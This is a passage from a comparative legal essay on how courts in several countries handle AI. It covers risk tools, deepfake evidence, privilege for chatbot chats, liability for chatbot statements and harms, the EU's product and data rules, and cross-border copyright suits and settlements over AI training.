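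Foreign academics have discussed *Loomis* at length, but foreign courts do not seem to have adopted it as a model. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered tests that prison officials used to assess an Indigenous inmate's risk. A statute required officials to take reasonable steps to keep their information accurate, and the court held that they had breached it by continuing to use the tests without checking whether the tests worked for Indigenous people. The court made the government agency responsible for checking the tests, whereas the Wisconsin court relied mainly on warnings to judges. The cases also differed in that Ewert was challenging his treatment in prison, while Loomis was challenging his sentence.

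### Alleged deepfakes and proposed Rule 707

Courts have mostly dealt with deepfakes, realistic AI-generated recordings, under their ordinary rules for proving that evidence is genuine. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge noticed that a supposed witness in a video spoke in a flat voice and her lips did not match her words. The judge concluded that the plaintiffs had knowingly submitted a deepfake and dismissed their case.

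Lawyers can also suggest that a genuine recording is fake. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the company's lawyers argued in 2023 that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. Another California judge rejected the argument because it would let any famous person disown their public statements.

AI-enhanced recordings cause a different problem, because the original is real but the software may have added details. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defence used AI to enhance a phone video of a shooting. The trial judge excluded the enhanced version because forensic video experts did not generally accept the method. ALFA International's *February 2026 Newsbyte* (2026) describes similar advice from the courts of South Australia, which give the example of a lawyer who asks an AI system to sharpen a blurred number plate and files the result without disclosing the edit. The system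 has to guess the missing details, so the image is at least partly fabricated. South Korea's judicial guidelines call for disclosure when AI has generated evidence, including video and audio, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Navigating AI in the Courts*.

In the United States, a federal rules committee has proposed Rule 707, which would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. A judge could admit this evidence only if it met the standard that Rule 702 sets for human experts. The evidence would have to help decide the case, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods that the machine applied reliably. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

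The public comment period ended in February 2026. ALFA International described the legal profession's reaction as mixed. Under the usual timetable, the rule cannot take effect before December 2027, because the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress all have a role in the process. For now, federal judges must use the existing rules.

Rule 707 would not have changed Loomis, because federal evidence rules do not bind Wisconsin's courts and mostly do not apply at sentencing even in federal cases. The rule also suits deepfakes poorly, because a party offers them as genuine recordings rather than as machine output. The committee drafted a separate deepfake rule but kept it in reserve.

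### Whether chatbot conversations are confidential

American courts have also had to decide whether litigants can obtain their opponents' conversations with chatbots. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a defendant had used Claude to prepare material for his defence and later shared it with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect these exchanges, because Claude is not a lawyer and its terms gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. He also refused to protect them as preparation for litigation, because the defendant's lawyers had not asked for the work.

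A judge in Michigan reached a different result the same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. He refused to make the plaintiff, who was representing herself, hand over her ChatGPT material. He treated the material as her own preparation for the case and ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not count as showing her work to the other side. The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because Warner was doing the work that a lawyer would otherwise have done.

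English judicial guidance tells users not to enter information into a public AI tool unless it is already public. The South Australian guidelines allow a lawyer to analyse an opponent's documents with a confidential AI tool. If other courts adopt this distinction between public and confidential tools, protection may depend heavily on which version of a product someone used. That would disadvantage people who cannot afford a lawyer and use a free chatbot.

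### Where judicial guidance was copied

Courts and international bodies now publish a lot of guidance on AI, much of it soft law. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* lists examples from more than a dozen countries. Some provisions are similar enough to suggest copying.

England's guidance for judges, first issued in December 2023, says lawyers have "a professional obligation to ensure" that the material they put before the court is "accurate and appropriate". Singapore's October 2024 guide uses the same phrase about obligation and requires material to be "independently verified, accurate, true, and appropriate". The shared wording makes copying likely, though both texts may have used an earlier source. New Zealand's courts also issued guidelines in December 2023.

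The rules on disclosing AI use are more alike in substance than in wording. English lawyers who use AI responsibly do not normally have to mention it, though this depends on the context. Singapore and New Zealand do not require disclosure unless the court asks. The Caribbean Court of Justice, the final court of appeal for several Caribbean countries, took a similar position in February 2025, adding that lawyers must be ready to explain how they checked the output. The similarity could come from borrowing, but the approach is an obvious compromise that courts could also have reached independently. Canada's Federal Court, by contrast, requires lawyers to declare AI-generated content.

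Spain and Colombia borrowed openly from international bodies. In 2018, the Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice adopted a charter with five principles for AI in courts: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency and fairness, and user control. Spain's justice ministry incorporated all five into its policy. Colombia's judicial council worked with UNESCO and based its guidelines on a UNESCO draft containing 13 principles.

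Colombia's guidelines require judges to disclose whether they used AI in a decision, how they used it and with which tools. English judges do not have to describe the research behind their judgments, and New Zealand judges do not have to disclose AI use. Jurisdictions can therefore agree that humans must remain responsible but differ on what the parties are entitled to know.

Guidance can gain legal force when a court uses it to judge someone's conduct. In *Tajudin*, Tan treated the lawyer's failure to follow Singapore's guide as one reason for finding that he had acted improperly. If the guide's wording on accuracy did come from England, advice written there helped a Singapore court decide who should pay costs.

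## Liability for what AI systems say and decide

People misled or harmed by an AI system usually have to sue under laws older than the system. Most of the rulings concern chatbots that misinform customers, contracts made by algorithms, harmful outputs, or automated decisions about people. Judges in these cases have openly borrowed from one another much less than Justice Bansal did in Delhi or the Singapore court did in *Tajudin*.

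### Chatbots that misinform customers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada did not allow this and refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

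Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and he rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

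*Moffatt v. Air Canada* became famous although it binds no court. In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman calls the decision an incremental development of the law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley, writing to other private-law scholars in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. No foreign judgment is known to rely on it.

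A German appeal court has since reached a similar result. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* describes a case against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose chatbot had wrongly presented its managing directors as medical specialists. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot's answers counted as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the ruling is consistent with the Canadian decision and that both suggest judges will treat chatbot statements like any other website content.

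The two courts probably reached similar conclusions independently. The Hamm judges applied German unfair competition law, under which a consumer association can sue over a misleading commercial statement without showing that any customer lost money. Moffatt had to prove carelessness and a loss. Both legal systems already made businesses answer for what their websites told customers, so neither court needed to rely on the other's ruling. The Hamm ruling is not final, since the judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

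### Contracts made by algorithms

In April 2017 a technical fault cut off market data on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. Trading software belonging to B2C2, a company that traded there, then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. The software used a fallback price that its programmer had set for times when it detected too few other offers. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

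In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. The doctrine of unilateral mistake lets a court set a contract aside if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other knew it. Both sides had traded through software, which cannot know anything in the relevant sense, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known.

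WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* sets out the test. The judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that mistake. They considered his knowledge from programming until the contract was formed, while the trial judge had considered only his knowledge at the time of programming. The trial judge's approach would have protected someone who later noticed the other side's mistake and left the software running. B2C2 won because its programmer had not expected such a mistake.

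Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. As *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, he would have set the contracts aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone fundamentally wrong. His test is better suited to software that trades without supervision. The majority's test makes contracts more certain, but it lets a trader keep an absurd windfall as long as nobody foresaw it.

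Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the majority included a former chief justice of Australia. Singapore appoints foreign judges to hear international commercial cases, so its courts can draw on foreign legal experience without citing foreign rulings.

Foreign courts took up a different part of the litigation, the trial judge's treatment of cryptocurrency as property. The High Court in London cited him on this in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), as did New Zealand's High Court in *Ruscoe v Cryptopia* (2020). Both courts had to decide who owned missing or stolen cryptocurrency, a common problem at the time. The test for the programmer's knowledge has mostly influenced law reformers. The Law Commission of England and Wales discussed it when advising the British government on smart contracts in 2021.

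The majority's test is also less suited to language models. B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output and a programmer could in principle predict its offers. Nobody can predict a language model's offers in that way, and if a company's AI agent exploited a customer's mistake that the agent's developers had never imagined, the test would usually favour the company.

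### False statements about people and companies

American defamation claimants must generally prove that the defendant was at fault. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) concerned a ChatGPT answer to a journalist, which falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT displayed warnings about errors and he soon discovered that the accusation was false. The judge also found that Walters had failed to show negligence or any harm.

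A German publisher had more success against Google. When someone typed the publisher's name into the search box, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, then said there were signs of fraud and connected the publisher with an unrelated company. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), the Munich court that also decided *GEMA*, granted an interim injunction against most of these statements.

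German law distinguishes between people who interfere with someone's rights directly and those who only contribute to the interference. The Federal Court of Justice treats ordinary search engines as contributors, so they have to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that Google had interfered directly because its AI overview organised the material in its own way and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could have compared the overview with those pages without contacting their authors. The judges added that people can use the internet well without AI summaries, which weakened the case for giving Google the protection that applies to search results.

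The warnings that helped OpenAI in Georgia did little to help Google. The Munich judges found that the overview gave readers no indication that it might be unreliable, and that a false statement is not normally excused because readers can check it. The publisher also sought an injunction, which does not require fault under German law. These differences explain much of the contrast with *Walters*. In their reasoning on Google's responsibility, the judges cite only German rulings and EU legislation. Google plans to appeal, according to the website Xpert.Digital.

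In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) groups the Munich and Hamm rulings with two from 2025. A Frankfurt court accepted this kind of liability in principle under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot had made up. Vetrugno sees convergence but leaves out a ruling that went the other way. In LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days after the Munich ruling, the court rejected a perfume company's trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated answers about imitations of its fragrances.

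Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges thought users would understand the answers as summaries of other websites. The law firm finds the Berlin approach closer to the traditional European distinction between publishers and intermediaries. But the cases may be compatible, because a trade mark owner usually has to show that the defendant used the mark in its own commercial communication, while the Munich publisher complained of statements that appeared on no other website. The Hamm appeal may help settle the question.

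In a case reported in January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in favour of a chatbot's developer. The chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus, then promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that a chatbot cannot make a promise on its developer's behalf without the developer's agreement. The court also treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault. He failed, partly because the developer had warned users about errors and taken steps to improve accuracy.

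In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft after its MSN portal attached his photograph to a story about another broadcaster's trial over alleged sexual misconduct. The case raises the question of who is responsible for automated selection, which no Irish court appears to have answered.

### Self-harm, and whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, including product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

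American product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that some consider these rules "highly punitive". If a court treats a chatbot as a service instead of a product, the claimant normally has to prove negligence. If the court treats the chatbot's output as protected speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution may defeat the claim.

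Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's complaints were about its design, such as the lack of reliable age checks, but not where they were about the ideas in the conversations. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive information, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. The criticism has some merit, since people plainly read chatbot output for its meaning. But Conway was only deciding whether the case could continue, and she left open whether the output is speech.

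She also refused to allow an immediate appeal. The parties then agreed to settle in January 2026. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes the speech question as unresolved. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI sought bankruptcy protection in October.

Similar claims against OpenAI are now before many American courts. Florida sued on 1 June (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states followed on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in their complaints. If the resulting judgments are similar, these shared passages will be one obvious explanation. Many private suits are also proceeding together in California. According to National Law Review, OpenAI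 calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings there, presumably to keep it outside product liability law.

Courts in different countries have asked different questions about the same technology:

| Country | Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Is the output protected speech, and is the chatbot a product? | *Garcia*: speech undecided; a product where the claim concerns design |
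| Germany | Whose statement is it? | Munich: Google's own. Berlin: a summary of other websites |
| Canada | Does the business answer for its chatbot? | *Moffatt*: yes, as part of its website |
| China | Is it a product or a service? | Hangzhou: a service, so the user must prove fault |

A foreign judge would therefore find it hard to apply all of *Garcia*. Germany has no equivalent of the First Amendment dispute, because its judges balance free expression against personality rights. The distinction between a product's design and the ideas it conveys would be easier to borrow, and European law already has a version of it.

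### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 1985 directive on defective products left it unclear whether software was a product. Its replacement, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, including AI systems and programs that users access online, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. EU countries must apply the new rules to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has applied them yet.

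The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
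- A company remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from software updates or machine learning under its control.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property (except property used only for work), and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so Moffatt could not have used it to recover his fare, nor could the Munich publisher have used it against Google. Those claims would remain under national law, and the EU has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants who had to prove fault.

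A claim like Garcia's would be harder to classify. The directive's preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product". *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, concerned an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the EU Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. American judges had reasoned similarly in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), after readers of a mushroom guide became seriously ill.

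A European parent would therefore have to argue that the chatbot itself was defective, for example because it encouraged dependence or failed to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. The developer would reply that the harm came from what the chatbot said. Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas could help a European court assess that reply, but it is difficult to apply to a language model because the model's design determines what it is likely to say.

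### Credit scores and other automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision.

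The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, the woman would have had little protection, because SCHUFA would have escaped Article 22 by leaving the decision to the bank, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The same reasoning could apply to other companies that sell risk scores, such as makers of software that screens job applicants.

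*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the explanation such a person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The court held that the credit agency must explain intelligibly which of her data it used and how. Giving her a complicated formula is not enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be, such as that she would have passed with a higher income. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

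Both judgments answered preliminary references, so they bind courts throughout the EU. Their persuasive force is easier to test in countries outside the EU that have similar statutes, where judges can choose whether to follow the judgments.

Britain is an obvious candidate to follow *SCHUFA* because it kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, and its judges may take account of newer EU rulings. But Parliament rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and they permit many more of these decisions as long as people can challenge them. *SCHUFA* could still help a British judge decide whether the credit agency or the bank made the decision.

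Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed, including credit decisions. The country's Superior Court of Justice had already ruled in 2014 that consumers could ask which personal information a credit-scoring agency had used and where it came from, but that the scoring formula was a business secret. The ruling predates both EU judgments and the GDPR, so its partial agreement with them on explanations does not come from borrowing. No court in either country is known to have adopted the EU readings.

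### Whether liability rulings travel less

Liability rulings seem to spread across borders less than copyright rulings. But the difference depends heavily on Justice Bansal's judgment, since most other copyright judges cited few or no foreign rulings. With so few cases, one well-researched liability judgment could reverse the impression.

Differences in tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation, are probably the main obstacle to rulings spreading across borders. Copyright judges share treaty language about reproduction and permitted uses, but no comparable treaty covers negligence or defamation. However, the test for algorithms in *Quoine* has not spread much in England and Australia either, even though common-law judges there would find the law in the case familiar. They may have had few similar disputes.

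Juries matter mainly in the United States. In 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. A foreign judge can learn from the verdict that Tesla lost, but not exactly why, because juries do not give reasons. A lack of reasons cannot explain why *Moffatt* or the German rulings have had so little influence abroad, since judges or a tribunal member decided those cases and gave reasons.

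Settlements also remove potential precedents, especially when they come before a court has examined the technology. *Garcia* settled when Judge Conway had ruled only on Garcia's allegations. *Bartz* settled too, but Bansal still relied on it because Judge Alsup had already ruled on evidence about how Anthropic trained its models. Insurers often prefer to settle, and some now offer policies that exclude harm from generative AI, but there is little evidence on how insurance has affected these cases.

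Statutory immunities make some rulings hard to compare. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims over content that other people provide. National Law Review expects AI companies to invoke it, although the defendants in *Garcia* did not. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it this protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the ruling because it will prolong lawsuits. If it also discourages companies from litigating as far as an appeal, foreign judges will have fewer authoritative rulings to read. Even so, the Munich judges had to decide a related question under EU law, whether an AI summary is Google's content or other people's. Their answer could be useful to an American judge.

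Some foreign families also sue in the United States, which leaves fewer liability cases in their own countries. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a claim in California by a Canadian mother, and its *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports one by the parents of a Chinese national. American courts offer these families juries and potentially large damages, and the defendant is based nearby.

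Under Kahn-Freund's test, rules on liability for accidents would probably transfer fairly well between countries, and the history of product liability supports this. California's Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products in 1963, most other American states followed, and the EU adopted a version in its 1985 directive. Japan and Australia then modelled statutes on the directive. The rule therefore began with judges but spread abroad through legislation. If AI liability spreads in the same way, other countries are more likely to copy the EU's 2024 directive than to follow *Moffatt* or *Garcia*.

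## How one country's ruling changes what companies do elsewhere

A ruling can also affect other countries even if no foreign judge or legislature copies it, because developers usually sell the same model in many countries. The court must first decide that it can hear a claim against a foreign company and that its country's law covers what the company did. If the company loses, the court orders it to pay or to change something. The company must then change the product everywhere, change it only in that country, or leave that market.

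Copyright claimants often fail at the start because of territoriality, the principle that a country's copyright law governs only acts done within its territory. Many of the models in dispute were trained in the United States, so a claimant elsewhere has to explain why the local court should consider the training.

### Whether a court can reach training abroad

Jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a case against a particular defendant. It is separate from a statute's territorial scope, so a claimant can win on jurisdiction but still lose because the copying happened in another country.

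British law gives copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their works in the United Kingdom, so in *Getty*, the company had to prove that Stability AI had copied its photographs there. DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement?* (2026) reports that some of Stability's staff and contractors were based in Britain, but witnesses said that all the work took place on cloud servers abroad and that nobody had downloaded the training datasets to a British computer. Getty dropped this claim during the trial. Its pending appeal, over whether an imported model can be an infringing copy, could make where a model is trained matter much less in Britain.

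Canadian courts have recently dealt with both jurisdiction and territorial scope. In *Toronto Star v. OpenAI* (2025), newspapers sued ten OpenAI companies in Ontario. According to National Law Review, OpenAI objected that the alleged infringement had occurred outside Canada. Justice Kimmel applied the Canadian test of a "real and substantial connection" between the dispute and the province. Under this test, courts presume they have jurisdiction if certain facts exist, and the defendant can try to rebut that presumption.

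According to Sookman (2025), the judge relied on three facts: some of the OpenAI companies did business in Ontario, the newspapers had a good arguable case that infringement took place there, and contracts connected with the dispute were made there. She kept six of the companies in the case and dismissed the claims against the other four. The Ontario Court of Appeal has since rejected OpenAI's appeal, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

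Kimmel did not decide whether Canada's Copyright Act covers the training, and OpenAI can still argue that it does not. Sookman criticises her for treating OpenAI's online activities as business in Ontario, although the Supreme Court of Canada has required a physical presence. He also cites Federal Court rulings that the right of reproduction depends only on where someone fixes the new copy, not on where the original was.

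On 24 November 2026, the Federal Court struck out a class action by four authors against Meta because Meta had copied their books and trained Llama in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). The ruling fits Sookman's second objection and does not contradict the Ontario rulings, which concerned jurisdiction. But it is a bad sign for the newspapers' claim about training. The newspapers may do better with their claims that OpenAI broke their websites' terms of use. Authors are also suing Meta in British Columbia and Quebec, so judges there will have to decide whether to follow the Federal Court.

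OpenAI told the Delhi High Court that it had no office in India and kept its training data on servers abroad. Justice Bansal ruled that Indian courts could hear ANI's case, deciding one of the three main questions listed in Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* (2026). Section 62 of the Copyright Act lets copyright owners sue where they live or do business, and ANI is based in Delhi. That section determines where in India an owner can sue, but does not itself extend Indian copyright to a server in another country.

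If OpenAI wins its appeal on whether Indian copyright law can apply to training abroad, Bansal's broad interpretation of fair dealing will matter much less, because developers that train abroad will not need a defence in India.

The EU's highest court heard arguments about territoriality in *Like Company v Google* in March 2026. Guadamuz (2026) reports in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* that Google accepted that Hungarian law applied, but said it could not cover training in another country. Google wanted the court to assess training and output separately. Advocate General Szpunar suggested that the court might instead have to consider together everything that led to the alleged infringement. He compared this to printing a book without permission in one country and selling it in another.

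Guadamuz objects to the comparison with a book because the book is the same copy in both countries, whereas training produces a model that does not contain the works. He prefers a comparison with someone who reads a copy in one country and recites or summarises it in another. His objection is strong for models that have memorised nothing, but the Munich court found in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that a model can contain the works. When a model does contain them, offering it abroad looks more like selling the book.

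Szpunar discussed training outside the EU in the part of his opinion that he considered hypothetical, so the judges may leave that issue undecided. He treated the chatbot's answers separately and concluded that EU law can regulate them without violating territoriality. Publishers may therefore have a claim over Gemini's answers to European readers even if they have none over its training.

The Munich court went furthest in *GEMA v Suno*, where it ruled on training that took place in the United States. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* explains that the judges relied on a German statute with a special rule on where collecting societies can sue, and read it as covering related infringements abroad. They then applied American law to the training and found that it was not fair use. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because Suno's outputs closely resembled the original songs and its service could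 replace them in the market.

Bristows calls this ruling, which is not final, the first in Europe to hold that training entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability. The court still respected territoriality in one sense, since it applied American law to the copying in America and German law to the outputs and the copies it found in models on German servers. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* adds that only collecting societies can use this route, so a photographer or record company could not bring the same claim about training.

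### The Anthropic settlement

A court can also affect companies abroad by making a dispute expensive, even without a final judgment. After ruling against Anthropic over its library of pirated books, Judge Alsup allowed the authors in *Bartz* to sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion.

The class covered books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Each book needed a standard publishing identifier and had to have been registered early enough with the US Copyright Office. Foreign authors could qualify, but many foreign books had no American registration. The final list had about 482,000 works, far fewer than the number of copies Anthropic had downloaded, partly because some copies were duplicates.

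The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,100 for each of the 482,000 works, before lawyers' fees. Much of the pressure to settle came from American law, which lets courts award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Damages could therefore have ranged from about $360 million to about $72 billion. A company facing that range might reasonably pay $1.5 billion even if it expected to win an appeal.

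Alsup first withheld approval because he wanted a complete list of works and a clearer claims process. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, and class members could then opt out or object before a final hearing. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. It released claims over the company's past conduct, including training on the listed books, but did not license future training or cover infringing outputs.

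A settlement sets a price for other claimants and developers, who can see what one company paid. It isn't a precedent, because the judge approving it asks whether the deal is fair to the class, without deciding who would have won. Alsup's earlier fair use ruling still exists, but it favoured Anthropic on training, so the $1.5 billion settlement does not prove that training on books is illegal.

The settlement price is also difficult to apply abroad. German courts, for instance, usually base copyright damages on actual loss, the infringer's profit or a reasonable licence fee, so a German author could not threaten Anthropic with $150,000 for each book. And the settlement paid for past piracy rather than for the permission a licence grants.

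The settlement's effect on licensing is uncertain. Prices of a few thousand dollars a book existed before it: in November 2024, HarperCollins was offering authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI training licence. Suno settled with Warner Music and agreed a licence in November 2025, but the lawsuits Suno itself faced may explain that deal. GEMA's new licensed dataset, which Bristows says contains around 178,000 sound files, also fits a wider move towards licensing that has several causes.

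The settlement did not end Anthropic's disputes abroad. The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a coalition that includes Canada's largest newspapers. The settlement covered books, so it could not resolve a dispute about news. It may have encouraged the newspapers to sue by showing that Anthropic would pay to end a lawsuit, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

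### Changing a product everywhere or in one country

In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to regulate companies worldwide through its own market. A company that has to meet a strict European rule may decide to follow it everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to make than two. Bradford gives five conditions:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
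- Its institutions can make rules and enforce them.
- They are willing to set strict rules.
- The rules concern something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, as opposed to capital.
- Companies cannot easily or cheaply follow different rules in different markets, which she calls non-divisibility.

Court orders meet some of these conditions. Germany and India are large markets, and the Munich judges have shown they are willing to be strict. Courts can also punish disobedience, but they depend on claimants to notice it. An order binds only the parties and often covers only a few works. The order in *GEMA v. OpenAI* concerned nine songs, and OpenAI responded that the case involved a limited set of lyrics and did not affect its users in Germany. A regulation that applied to every developer would be harder to dismiss this way.

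Whether a company can limit a change to one country depends on what the court orders. Developers can block certain answers for users in one country, much as streaming services block films. Removing a song from a trained model is harder, and the reliable method is to train a new model without it. Since training a large model is expensive, a developer that retrained would probably use the new model everywhere. An order about the model itself is therefore more likely to have global effects than an order about its outputs.

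The *Suno* order covers conduct in both Germany and the United States. Suno must stop training on the songs, storing them in its models, offering the resulting models in Germany and producing infringing adaptations. To comply with the last two parts, it could withdraw the models from Germany and use a filter to prevent the adaptations. But the court also ordered it to stop copying the songs "within the territory of the United States of America", according to Bristows' translation, and leaving Germany would not satisfy that part of the order.

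Such an order may be hard to enforce abroad, and some courts choose not to impose their rules worldwide. German courts can fine a company up to €250,000 for each breach, but GEMA might need help from an American court if Suno had few assets in Europe. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for Google to remove certain websites from its search results worldwide. Google then persuaded a federal judge in California to block enforcement of the order in the United States. Two years later, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's right to be forgotten did not generally require Google to remove search results worldwide.

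There is no well-documented case of an AI developer changing a model or its filters worldwide because of a national court ruling. The closest example is a May 2025 order about data, in which an American judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright suit required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted. The order affected users in Europe as well as in the United States until OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. It applied regardless of where users lived because OpenAI controlled the data and was a party to the case.

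Regulators provide better examples of developers changing their products. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service in late April after adding an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. A few days earlier, it had given users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI said it had been working on the setting for months and that the ban was not the reason, although the change looks like a Brussels effect.

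After complaints in January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was making sexualised images of real people, X said it had stopped users worldwide from using Grok's account on the network to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Several governments and regulators were putting pressure on X at the time, so the worldwide restriction can't be attributed to any one country.

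### Moving training to a permissive country

A developer could also respond to strict courts by training its models in another country. Japan has allowed AI training on copyrighted works since 2019, unless the purpose is to enjoy the expression in them or the use unreasonably harms the owner. Singapore's 2021 law permits copying for computational data analysis if the developer has lawful access, and contracts cannot override this permission. Unlike the EU, neither country gives copyright owners a right to opt out.

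The Canadian ruling in Meta's favour shows that training abroad can protect a developer, but Meta did not have to move anything to benefit. No developer is known to have moved its training after losing a copyright case. Companies also choose where to train based on access to electricity, chips and engineers, and many already train in the United States, where the law may turn out to be fairly favourable. A permissive copyright law is probably better at attracting a company that has not yet built its data centre than at persuading one to relocate.

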